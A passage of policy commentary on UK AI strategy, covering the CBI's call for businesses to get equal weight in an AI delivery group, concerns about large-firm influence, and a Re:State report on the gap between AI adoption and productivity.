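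The CBI mainly worries that private firms will get too little attention. It describes the prime minister's AI Taskforce as leading on the public sector, and wants the delivery group to give businesses equal weight. The government describes the Taskforce more broadly. Western told MPs that it would drive "overall AI strategy" and unlock opportunities for growth. That could include private firms, but it doesn't commit the government to giving them equal attention.

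The CBI would convene the delivery group, and its taskforce for the report included Accenture and Lloyds, which employ two of the Champions. Large companies would therefore have a good deal of influence over what counted as success. Unions and small firms should have seats on any such group, and somebody outside it should check the results.

*From ambition to action*, published by the think tank Re:State on 3 December, is based on a discussion with Narayan at the Labour Party conference. It describes a large gap between workers trying out AI tools and firms becoming more productive, and calls for skills, infrastructure and investment to close it. The Champions had described much the same gap in June, so the minister did not need another description of it. It would be more useful for him to publish a list of the June schemes showing who is now responsible for each and how much of its money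 has reached firms.
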